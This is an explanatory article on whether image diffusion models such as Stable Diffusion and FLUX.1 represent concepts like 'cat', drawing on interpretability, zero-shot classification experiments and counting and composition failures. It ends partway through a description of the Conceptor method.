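# Whether image models represent concepts, and what their failures at counting and composition show

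## How text-to-image models work and what it means to represent a concept

A text-to-image model is a neural network, or several working together, that produces an image from a written description called a prompt. Since 2022, many of the best-known ones have been diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, guided by the prompt. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 are examples. Both companies have published model weights, so outside researchers can examine what happens inside the models.

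Text-to-image models can draw cats and dogs that pass for photographs. They also draw five cats when the prompt asks for three, give the dog's colour to the cat, and include an elephant when the prompt asks for a room without one. On one view, the models have concepts such as *cat*, and the errors come from the network that processes the prompt, the captions in the training data, or the layout of the scene. On another, the models only associate words with visual features, and these errors are what association alone would produce. Deciding between these views requires some knowledge of how the models generate images and a standard for what counts as representing a concept.

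### From prompt to picture

Given the prompt "a photo of a cat", a text encoder, which is separate from the network that makes the image, splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Two encoders that recur in this field are CLIP and T5. OpenAI trained CLIP on hundreds of millions of image–caption pairs to give a caption and its picture similar vectors, and Google trained T5 on text alone. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained the encoder together with the image model. Stable Diffusion instead uses an encoder that was already trained and leaves it unchanged. Its vectors for "cat" and "three" were therefore fixed before the image model's training began, and that training could only teach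 the model how to use them.

The next input is the starting noise, an array of random numbers. It is smaller than the finished picture because the model works on compressed versions of images, called latents. An autoencoder, a pair of networks, compresses images into latents and restores them. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. FLUX.1 has sixteen numbers per cell. A seed fixes the noise, so the same seed, prompt and settings give the same image. An experimenter can therefore change one word of the prompt while keeping the noise and settings the same. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), a study of number words, required each machine to reproduce two stored pictures pixel for pixel before making new ones.

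The denoiser does the drawing. To train it, engineers compress a captioned picture into latents $z$, mix in random noise $\epsilon$ in an amount that depends on a step number $t$, and have the network predict the noise from the mixture $z_t$. The loss that Rombach and colleagues minimise is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2\,\right]$$

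where $y$ is the caption, $\tau(y)$ its encoded form and $\epsilon_\theta$ the denoiser's prediction. In words: the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise, averaged over pictures, captions, noise samples and noise levels. Nothing in it refers to cats, let alone to how many there are. If the picture shows five cats and the prediction would suit four, the only penalty is some extra error in the region of the fifth. (The same error can serve as a classifier, if one compares how well "a cat" and "a dog" help to denoise a given photograph.)

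Newer models use a variant called rectified flow. The mixture lies on a straight line between picture and noise, $z_t = (1-t)z + t\epsilon$, and the network predicts the direction of that line, $\epsilon - z$. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, shows that this amounts to the old noise-prediction loss with different weights on the noise levels. The change matters little to the question of whether image models represent concepts.

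To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser again and again. With rectified flow each step is simply

$$z_{t-\Delta} = z_t - \Delta \cdot v_\theta(z_t, t, \text{prompt})$$

that is, a small move of size $\Delta$ along the predicted direction $v_\theta$, away from noise. Fifty steps is a common number, though some models have had extra training that lets them manage with four. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict averages. At the very first step, where the input is nothing but noise, the best prediction points towards the mean of all the training pictures that fit the prompt, which for "a photo of a cat" would be a blur. Each step then narrows the possibilities. The work that Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, review agrees that coarse structure settles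 early and detail late. This gives the noise and the early steps a large say in where the objects go.

The prompt enters through attention. In the version that Rombach and colleagues used, cross-attention, every patch of the image supplies a query vector and every token of the prompt supplies a key and a value:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

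Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the match between a patch's query and all the keys into weights that sum to one across the words. A patch whose query matches the key of "cat" receives mostly the value of "cat". The total weight a word receives across patches is not fixed, so ten patches or a thousand can draw on "cat", in one clump or in five. Cross-attention by itself does not count the cats, so any coordination about their number has to come from the exchange among the image patches.

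Most models also use guidance. The program runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) gives the rule as used with SDXL, a large Stable Diffusion model. Written for noise predictions, with $c$ for the encoded prompt and $\varnothing$ for an empty one, it is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

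With $w=1$ this is the ordinary prediction; with $w=4$ the prompt has four times the effect. This requires training on some cases without a prompt. Esser and colleagues blanked each of their three text encoders independently about 46% of the time, which leaves roughly one case in ten with no text. FLUX.1 takes the guidance strength as an additional input. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, worked this out from the public code, since Black Forest Labs had released no technical documentation at the time. Guidance slightly complicates any inference from pictures to concepts, because a cat generated with guidance looks more emphatically like a cat than one generated from the model's own estimate.

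After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latents into pixels in a single pass. The decoder never receives the prompt, so if the image shows five cats when the prompt specified three, the error occurred before decoding.

### U-Nets, two-stream transformers and their encoders

The denoiser of the early Stable Diffusion models is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image grid in stages and then expands it again, with cross-attention layers along the way. According to *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), the U-Net has 860 million parameters in versions 1.4 and 1.5 and 2.6 billion in SDXL. The same text token vectors go into every cross-attention layer at every step, and changes in the image don't alter them.

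Esser and colleagues replaced the U-Net with a transformer that processes prompt tokens and image patches in two streams, each with its own weights. The streams exchange information through joint attention, which concatenates their queries, keys and values so that words and image patches can attend to each other. In a comparison on one public dataset, this design clearly beat a transformer with ordinary cross-attention on validation loss and image quality. Adding a third set of weights, to process CLIP and T5 tokens separately, helped little.

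Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 both descend from this design, but they differ in whether text and image tokens stay in separate streams, which matters when looking for features. According to *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), all 24 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium keep the streams separate. FLUX.1 has 19 such double-stream blocks, followed by 38 single-stream blocks in which text and image tokens share one set of weights. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, FLUX.1 handles 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. At the end, the model discards the text tokens and keeps the image tokens (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025, *FLUX.1 Kontext*).

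| Model family | Denoiser | Text encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 | U-Net | CLIP ViT-L |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, 2.1 | U-Net | OpenCLIP ViT-H |
| SDXL | U-Net | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5 | Two-stream transformer | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG and T5-XXL |
| FLUX.1 | Double-stream, then single-stream blocks | CLIP ViT-L and T5-XXL |
| Qwen-Image | Two-stream transformer | Qwen2.5-VL |
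| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Two-stream transformer | Qwen3-VL |

OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. The models in the last two rows, both from the Chinese company Alibaba, replace such encoders with a full language model that also accepts images. One reason given in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) is that such a model's language and visual spaces are already aligned. Qwen-Image-2.0 keeps this design but uses a newer encoder (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026).

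FLUX.1 uses its two text encoders differently, which the table does not show. CLIP contributes a single vector for the whole prompt, which adjusts the scale of activations throughout the network, while T5 contributes one vector per token. Esser and colleagues remark that a single pooled vector keeps only coarse information about the text. The difference between "a cat left of a dog" and "a dog left of a cat" is a finer detail, so FLUX.1 presumably gets it from T5.

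The architecture also determines where researchers can look for a concept. In a U-Net, the text representation of "cat" is a fixed input that the denoiser uses to produce an image of a cat. In a two-stream model, the text activations change from block to block and take in information from the image. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) uses this property in FLUX.2, the successor to FLUX.1, by transplanting text activations from the middle of one run into a run with an empty prompt and examining the resulting image.

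### Four tests of representing a concept

"The model represents cats" can mean several things, and most of the disagreement about image models goes away once people say which one they mean. Four tests cover the claims that researchers make.

1. **Readout.** A simple classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a cat is present.
2. **Intervention.** Changing the activations in question changes the image as predicted. Weaken "cat" and the cat disappears while the sofa stays.
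3. **Variety.** The same internal state covers cats seen from behind, hairless cats, cats in mosaics and cats half hidden by a curtain.
4. **Recombination.** The concept goes together freely with the others the model has: three cats, a blue cat beside a red dog, a cat left of a horse. This requires binding, which means keeping track of which property or position belongs to which object. The hardest version is compositional generalization, correct combinations of known concepts that never occurred together in training.

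Reading a concept out of a model's activations is much weaker evidence that the model represents it than intervening on those activations. A good classifier can find the cat in a photograph, but nobody would say the photograph has a concept of a cat. A powerful classifier may be working out the concept itself. Even a very simple one shows only that the information is present, and the rest of the network may not use it. Number words are the clearest case. A classifier can almost certainly recover "three" from the text activations for "three cats", since the word is in the prompt. The same model may still draw five cats, and the readout would then explain nothing about the picture.

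An experiment by Esser and colleagues shows that the amount of information in a text encoder's vectors can be a poor guide to what the denoiser needs from them. T5-XXL, with 4.7 billion parameters, is by far the largest of the three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3, and its vectors surely hold a great deal about the prompt. The researchers replaced those vectors with zeros and had people compare the resulting pictures with the full model's. The version without T5 still won 50% of comparisons on looks and 46% on following the prompt, where 50% means no difference. It fell clearly behind only on written text inside the picture, at 38%.

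That result also shows the limits of intervention. The small effect of removing T5 doesn't prove that the denoiser ignores T5 when it is present, because the two CLIP encoders were still running and training had accustomed the model to missing encoders. An intervention may have no effect because the information has a second route. An effect can also mislead, since a large enough change to any activation will alter the picture, if only by ruining it. A change in the picture is evidence for an activation's label only if somebody predicted it from the label, the rest of the picture stays in place, and a push of the same size in an arbitrary direction doesn't produce it.

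### Two senses of "concept"

The tests can be grouped by two older ideas of what a concept is. On the first, having the concept *cat* means being able to tell cats from other things across a wide range of appearances, and to come up with new examples. The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends deep networks on this ground in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018). John Locke had puzzled over how a general idea of a triangle could cover both equilateral and scalene triangles when every triangle we see has one particular shape. Buckner answers that a deep convolutional network shows how. Layer by layer, the network transforms its input so that differences irrelevant to the category (pose, lighting, position in the frame) matter less and less, until very different cats end up close together and apart from the dogs. He calls this transformational abstraction. His main examples are networks that classify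 images. A diffusion model would also have to go from the category to new instances, and it appears to do so.

The second idea is that a concept is a part that recombines systematically. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans made this a condition on thought, which he called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that *a* is F, and who also has the idea of being G, must be able to think that *a* is G. On Evans's account, a creature that could think "Tom is happy" and "Ann is tall" but not "Tom is tall" would not have thoughts built from concepts of Tom and of tallness.

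Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar observation to criticize neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this systematicity and explained it by the two thoughts having the same parts in a different arrangement. They argued that nothing about networks as such guarantees systematicity, since one can train a network to handle the first thought and not the second. This is a narrower claim than the one people often attribute to them, that a network can never behave systematically.

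None of these authors was writing about image generators, and drawing is not thinking, but their ideas extend fairly naturally to image models. The second idea implies that a model that can draw a horse, and can draw a cat left of a dog, should also be able to draw a horse left of a dog and a dog left of a cat.

A hypothetical model might be able to draw every noun in many forms, but place the objects in a prompt according to the starting noise. It could draw a tabby cat, a hairless cat or a stained-glass cat, and its cat representation would pass the tests of readout, intervention and variety. It would even pass the easier cases of recombination, because "a cat on a beach" needs only a cat and a beach in one frame. Given "a cat left of a dog", it would draw both animals, but if they stood side by side, the order would be right only about half the time. It would treat "a dog left of a cat"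 the same way, because the prompt contains the same words.

Such a model would have trouble with "three" for a different reason. Cats look alike, but three cats, three spoons and three bridges have only their number in common. The model could learn what pictures captioned "three cats" tend to look like, and so do better than chance on cats, but this wouldn't help it draw three pineapples. It would have *cat* in the first sense but lack *three* and *left of* in the second, and its pictures of cats wouldn't reveal this, however good they were.

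Some real models have shown this pattern. Esser and colleagues report scores on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether pictures match simple prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 97% for a single object, 35% for counting and 4% for relative position. The position score makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the model drew two requested objects in only 38% of cases. The best version of Stable Diffusion 3 is a clearer example. It draws two requested objects 94% of the time but scores only 33% on position. With four possible relations, that is not obviously better than placing the objects at random.

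A low score alone doesn't show that a model lacks a concept or that its architecture is at fault. The same paper compares two models that were identical except for their training captions. One was trained on the original captions, and the other on a set in which an image-describing model had rewritten half of them in more detail. The second model scored higher on position (18% versus 6.5%), counting (42% versus 33%), and giving the right colour to the right object (25% versus 12%). Part of the problem was evidently that people who caption pictures seldom mention which object is to the left of which. But 18% is still a low score, and better captions could have taught the model more associations without teaching it the spatial relation.

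### Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

Applying the readout and intervention tests requires something to read and something to change. Single neurons are poor candidates, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers look instead for features: directions in the space of activations that each respond to one recognisable thing, such as cats or the colour red. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of Yeung and colleagues, who apply it to Stable Diffusion 1.5,

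$$h = S(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation, the encoder, turns the activation $x$ into a list $h$ of feature strengths. The function $S$ sets most of them to zero, for example by keeping only the largest. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from the strengths that remain. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature. Training makes $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ small while keeping $h$ sparse. It uses no labels, so a person has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the pictures, and the places in them, where it is strong.

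Suppose, as an invented example, that activations have only two components and the dictionary has three features: "cat" is the direction (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1) and "grass" is (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder measures how far the activation $x$ points along each direction, subtracts 0.2, and sets negative results to zero. The decoder has no bias. At one image patch, $x$ = (3.2, 0.1). The cat strength is 3.2 − 0.2 = 3.0. The results for dog (0.1 − 0.2) and grass are negative, so both strengths become zero. The decoder returns 3.0 × (1, 0) = (3.0, 0). The dictionary therefore represents the patch as "cat, strength 3" and leaves a remainder of (0.2, 0.1) unexplained.

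The steps so far only read features from the activation. Steering changes them, by strengthening, weakening or reversing a feature during generation to see how the image changes. To remove the cat, we subtract its contribution, which leaves (0.2, 0.1). To put a dog there, we add 3.0 × (0, 1), which gives (0.2, 3.1). The denoiser then continues from the altered activation. If the labels are right, a dog should appear on the same sofa, where the cat would have been. If the image becomes incoherent, or the sofa disappears too, then the label "cat" was wrong or incomplete.

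Researchers steer at different points in the model. Mazur and colleagues multiply a feature's strength by a chosen factor at every image or text position and normally at every step, using negative factors to reverse the feature. Their dictionaries come from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. *SHIFT* (2026) also steers FLUX.1, mostly in the double-stream blocks, where text and image are still separate. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) intervenes earlier, turning features down in the text encoder before its output reaches the denoiser. An effect there shows that the image depends on the encoded word, but it is little evidence of how the denoiser itself represents a concept such as a cat.

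Two cautions apply to all of this work. First, a concept may involve several features. Tian and colleagues treat each concept as a combination of features, some of which it shares with other concepts. "Nudity" and "person" both involve the human body, so crudely switching off one damages the other. Mazur and colleagues say that what they name as one feature in a case study is often a group of two to six. Second, a dictionary describes only part of a model's activations. Yeung and colleagues trained theirs on activations from 50,000 generated pictures, with 3,840 features, of which about 50 were active for each image position over six sampled steps. Their two main variants captured 47% and 58% of the variance in the activations. The rest doesn't show up as features, so failing to find a feature for "three" is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

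A direction in a model's activations that is strong whenever the prompt contains "three" may only track the word, or the look of small groups. If it represents the number, strengthening it would also have to turn two cats into three, and two spoons into three.

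## Stable Diffusion as a classifier of cats and dogs

Researchers can use Stable Diffusion's noise predictions to test whether it distinguishes cats from dogs, without looking for features inside it. They add noise to a photograph and have the denoiser predict that noise twice, once with the prompt "a cat" and once with "a dog". They repeat this many times with fresh noise and label the photograph with the prompt that gives the smaller average error. The method needs no extra training because the denoiser is already trained to predict noise.

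*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to Stable Diffusion. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets no labelled examples of the task. In the same month, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) tested nearly the same method on Stable Diffusion and on Imagen, a Google text-to-image model.

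### From Bayes' rule to a comparison of errors

A text-to-image model captures how probable a picture $x$ is given a label $c$. A classifier needs the reverse, the probability of the label given the picture. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{c'}p(x\mid c')\,p(c')}$$

If all labels are equally probable beforehand, the $p(c)$ terms cancel, and the best label is the one under which the picture is most probable.

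Diffusion models don't provide $p(x\mid c)$ exactly. Their training loss, however, gives a lower bound on its logarithm. In the notation used earlier for the loss,

$$\log p(x\mid c)\;\geq\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,w_t\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c))\|^2\,\right]+\text{const}$$

where $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level, and the constant leaves out one small term that does depend on the label. A smaller error means a higher bound. Li and colleagues set every weight to 1 and estimated the average from $N$ random pairs of noise level and noise:

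$$\hat{c}=\arg\min_{c}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t_i},t_i,\tau(c))\|^2$$

The derivation is slightly loose, since the bound may be tighter for one label than for another. It also concerns the probability of the whole picture, including, for example, the sofa a cat is lying on.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The photograph shows a cat, and each row uses one random noise for both prompts.

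| Noise | Error with "a cat" | Error with "a dog" | Dog minus cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.419 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.295 | −0.002 |
| 3 | 0.530 | 0.541 | 0.011 |
| Average | 0.413 | 0.418 | 0.005 |

The classifier outputs "cat" by a small margin. With noise 2 alone, it would have output "dog". The errors differ far more between rows than between prompts, so it is important to use the same noise for both prompts. If "a cat" had only noise 3 and "a dog" only noise 2, "dog" would win easily for reasons unrelated to the animal. Li and colleagues saw this pattern when they tested the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" on a photograph of a Great Pyrenees. The error varied widely from noise to noise, while the difference between the prompts was much steadier. Clark and Jaini needed about 100 times fewer samples when they used the same noise for every prompt.

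The method is still slow. For pet breeds, Li and colleagues scored every breed 25 times, kept the best five, and scored those another 225 times each. This took 18 seconds per photograph on a good consumer graphics card. An ImageNet photograph, with a thousand possible labels, took about 1,000 seconds. Neither group proposed the method for practical use.

### Pet breeds and ImageNet

Both groups tested diffusion models on the Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset, which contains photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, and on ImageNet, whose thousand categories range from animals to household objects. They compared them with CLIP, which classifies a picture by finding the label whose text vector is most similar to the picture's vector. The first three rows below are from Li and colleagues, and the last three are from Clark and Jaini.

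| Model | Pet breeds | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 87.3% | 61.4% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 85.4% | 58.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 94.6% | 76.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| Imagen (64 by 64 pixels) | 66.5% | 62.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 89.9% | 75.1% |

Random guessing would get under 3% of the breeds right. Telling cats from dogs is presumably easier than identifying breeds. On STL-10, a set of ten everyday categories that include cats and dogs, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 95.4%. The model is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising the test photographs, because fewer than 1% of the pet photographs would have passed the filters on its training data. Most of them are too small to pass, though, so the training data may have included larger copies of some.

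Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored slightly higher than an early, small version of CLIP and clearly lower than OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. The second comparison is more informative because Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses OpenCLIP ViT-H/14's text encoder, so both models worked from the same encoded label. For Imagen, the fairer comparison is with CLIP on pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, where CLIP's scores fell to 76.0% on pets and 63.4% on ImageNet.

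The broad result is more reliable than the exact figures. When Li and colleagues compared releases of Stable Diffusion, version 1.4 scored 87.4% on pets, fifteen points more than Clark and Jaini got from the same version. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues got 59.2%, while Clark and Jaini got 61.9%. The two groups weighted the noise levels differently and had different rules for dropping unlikely labels. The 87.3% in the table comes from averaging absolute errors, which the derivation doesn't justify, and using squared errors gives 86.3%. These accuracies depend on the scoring method as well as the model, so they don't measure how much the model "knows" about cats.

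### What later work corrected

Later papers confirm that the method works but are more critical of how it works. *Noise Matters* (Wang and Chen, 2025) focuses on the problem in row 2 of the invented example, where the same photograph can get a different label when the random noise changes. It argues that noise helps only if it destroys the parts of a picture that distinguish the labels, because the denoiser then has to use the label to restore them. Those parts are overall shapes for cars and aeroplanes, and fine patterns for "banded" and "dotted" textures.

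So Wang and Chen trained the noise, with a small network to adapt it to each picture. With two labelled examples per category, one trained noise classified images better than an average over five random ones across eight datasets. This confirms that random noise had been obscuring some of the category information. Some of the gain may also have come from the labelled examples, so the improved scores are a less pure measure of what was already in the diffusion model.

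The more serious correction concerns backgrounds. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 2 on 20 ImageNet categories, using photographs in which the object stays the same and the background changes.

| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated from the category name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
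| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

A background made to suit the category raised Stable Diffusion's accuracy, and an unsuitable one lowered it by up to 19 points. OpenCLIP lost at most about seven. With the background gone, OpenCLIP was nearly as good as before, while Stable Diffusion was ten points worse. (A dog cut out and placed on nothing is also an odd picture for a model of ordinary pictures, which may account for part of that drop.)

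Fathi and colleagues attribute this to the scoring rule, which adds up errors over the whole picture, so large regions count for more. But that can't be the only cause. If the denoiser predicted the same background for "cat" and "dog", the background's error would cancel when the two scores were compared, however large the background was. The denoiser must therefore predict somewhat different backgrounds for different labels. This isn't a defect in a generator, since cats appear on sofas more often than wolves do, but it means a correct classification may depend partly on the background.

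Large objects cause similar trouble. In another test, pictures contained two to five objects, one much bigger than the rest, and the classifier chose between a correct caption and one with a single wrong object. When the wrong word concerned the big object, it chose correctly 95% of the time. When it concerned a small one, accuracy fell to 59%, where a coin would get 50%. OpenCLIP fell from nearly 100% to 77%. The same tendencies appeared when Fathi and colleagues repeated part of the work on Stable Diffusion 3, so they are not peculiar to U-Nets. (On captions that combine the same words differently, the method does well only under some conditions, as Jeong, Uselis and colleagues found in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025).)

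### Shape against texture

If the classifier is partly recognising sofas, it may also be recognising the cat itself by its fur. A standard test uses pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call this a cat, but many image classifiers trained on ImageNet label it an elephant.

Clark and Jaini counted how often each model gave the label of the shape. Imagen did so for 84.4% of the pictures, Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 72.5% and CLIP for 51.6%. ViT-22B, a classifier with 22 billion parameters, managed 68.7%. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used a related measure called shape bias, which ignores answers that match neither cue:

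$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}}$$

If a model gives the shape's label 70 times, the texture's 5 times and some third label 25 times, its shape bias is 70/75, or 93%. Stable Diffusion also scored 93%, Imagen scored 99%, and human observers averaged 96%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks for a concept in Buckner's sense, where the category survives large changes of surface, because much of the effect probably comes from the noise. Noise hides fine texture before it hides outlines, so a classifier that sees only noisy pictures has to rely more on shape. Jaini and colleagues checked this with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, which can't generate pictures. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78% when they added diffusion-style noise to the pictures in both training and testing, although its accuracy on distorted pictures in general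 fell from 56% to 43%. The remaining gap between 78% and Stable Diffusion's 93% might reflect the training data, the text encoder or the generative task.

The measure also depends on how the labels are prompted. CLIP's shape bias was 80% with a single prompt per label and 57% with an average over eighty prompts. Still, the test establishes that Stable Diffusion's category information includes more than fur patterns.

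### Restoring partly noised pictures

The classifier keeps the photograph fixed and varies the label. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) instead added noise to a picture up to some step $t$, let a diffusion model remove it, and examined the resulting picture. The model had learned from ImageNet pictures without labels or captions, so the experiment involved no text. Step $t=0$ is the clean picture, and $t=T=1000$ is pure noise.

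When a little noise is added to a picture of a leopard and then removed, the result is still a leopard, with slightly different eyes. When the noise is nearly complete, the result is unrelated to the original. The restored picture changes category fairly suddenly, around $t\approx T/2$, but it can keep pieces of the original. One leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and with more noise it became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. A dog's paws and ears ended up on a jaguar, and the shape of a car's headlights reappeared in the armrests of a sofa.

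Sclocchi and colleagues measured this on 10,000 pictures by feeding the originals and the restored versions to a separate image classifier and comparing its activations layer by layer. Similarity in the final layer, which holds the category scores, dropped sharply near $T/2$. Similarity in the early layers, which respond to local detail, fell gradually and was higher than in any other layer past the transition.

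The category change is not fixed at the halfway mark. A later measurement in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) puts it at about 0.6 to 0.7 of $T$. The measurement used CLIP vectors and was based on 344 pictures, each restored 128 times. At that point, changes in one part of a picture were correlated with changes across the frame, as one would expect if the whole animal were being replaced.

*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that noise wipes out high image frequencies before low ones, so it is surprising at first that small parts outlast the broad outline. Sclocchi and colleagues explain the result with artificial data structured like a family tree. A rule replaces the category at the top with $s$ parts, further rules replace each part with $s$ smaller parts, and so on down to the "pixels" at the bottom. Each symbol comes from an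 alphabet of $v$ and has $m$ alternative expansions, much as a head can have pointed or floppy ears. No two symbols share an expansion, so a clean bottom row determines everything above it.

For such data the best possible denoiser can be calculated. Let $p$ be the average probability that it gives to the correct symbol at one level, and $p'$ the same thing one level up. An approximation gives

$$p'=\frac{a+rf(1-a)}{a+f(1-a)},\qquad a=p^s,\quad r=\frac{m-1}{mv-1},\quad f=\frac{m}{v^{s-1}}$$

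Here $a$ is the chance that all $s$ parts are right, and $f$ is the fraction of all possible combinations of parts that the rules permit. The number $r$ is the share of the other permitted combinations that also belong to the correct symbol, so it accounts for mistakes that still give the right symbol. If $sf$ is below 1, few enough combinations are permitted that neighbouring parts can correct each other's errors, and a threshold appears. One of the paper's settings is $v=32$, $m=8$, $s=2$, with ten levels, which makes $f=0.25$ and $sf=0.5$. The formula then gives a threshold near $p=0.29$. If $p=0.5$ at the bottom, the category is more than 99% certain after ten levels, but if $p=0.2$, it ends up at about 1 in 32, which is no better than guessing.

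Yet at $p=0.2$ each bottom symbol is still more than six times likelier than chance. This is how, in this model, a category can vanish while some of its parts remain. Too few parts survive to determine the category, so the denoiser can build something else around them.

The theory matches the experiment impressively well for so simple a model. This supports the idea that diffusion models produce pictures by combining parts at several scales rather than merely retrieving whole cats. But the theory describes an ideal denoiser, regardless of how it works internally. Any system that had learned the statistics of such data well enough would show the same transition, even if it had no internal state that represented the category. The threshold therefore depends at least as much on the pictures as on the network.

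It may also explain why, when Li and colleagues used a single noise level, accuracy on pet breeds was highest around step 500 of 1,000. With little noise, the picture still shows the breed, so the label adds nothing to the prediction. With too much, hardly anything of the animal is left to compare with the label. The models and noise schedules differ, so the agreement on "about half" may be partly coincidence.

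### From telling apart to drawing

The diffusion classifier is better evidence than an ordinary readout because it needs no second network to interpret the model's activations. It uses the denoiser's prediction, which also moves a picture away from noise during generation. If the word "cat" makes that prediction more accurate on photographs of cats than "dog" does, the word has the right kind of influence on what the model draws.

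How it has that influence remains open. Bayes' rule turns any sufficiently good model of captioned pictures into a classifier, whether the model contains a single reusable representation of cats or thousands of separate associations between "cat" and ears, whiskers and sofas. Classification is also easier than generation in one respect, because at moderate noise levels the photograph still shows the animal's outline and position, while a model that starts from pure noise has to produce them.

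Some failures appear in both recognition and drawing. Stable Diffusion 2.0 distinguished two cat breeds, Birman and Ragdoll, with 45% accuracy. When Li and colleagues used it to reconstruct a photograph of a Birman under each name, the two results looked very similar. Training it further on 175 pictures of the two breeds raised accuracy to 85%. Likewise, the models that Jaini and colleagues tested were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they had trouble drawing an upside-down dog. These cases suggest that the failures in recognition and drawing have a common source, but it could just as easily be the text encoder or a shortage of suitable training pictures as a missing concept.

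Li and colleagues got a weaker result when they had Stable Diffusion 2.0 generate 10,000 pictures of each pet breed and trained an ordinary classifier on them. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs was 31.3%, compared with 87.3% for the method that compares errors. Generated pictures differ from photographs in many ways that could mislead a classifier, so the gap doesn't measure how badly Stable Diffusion draws the breeds. It does mean that high accuracy in telling breeds apart doesn't guarantee that the generated pictures will contain the same distinctions in a usable form.

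## What Stable Diffusion builds a concept from

The classifier experiments could not show whether Stable Diffusion uses one reusable representation for "cat" or many separate associations. Researchers have tried to find out by rewriting a concept as a mixture of other words and by looking for features in the denoiser's activations.

### Concepts as mixtures of words

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, took the first route with a method named Conceptor. Take the concept "a president". Stable Diffusion 2.1 first makes 100 pictures from that prompt. Conceptor then searches for a substitute for the word "president", a pseudo-token that is a weighted sum of the vectors of ordinary vocabulary tokens:

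$$w^*=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i w_i,\qquad \alpha_i\geq 0$$

Here $w_i$ is the text encoder's input vector for a token such as "suit", and $\alpha_i$ is the token's weight. From a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Conceptor selects the 5,000 that best match the average picture according to CLIP. The final sum keeps the $n=50$ with the largest weights.

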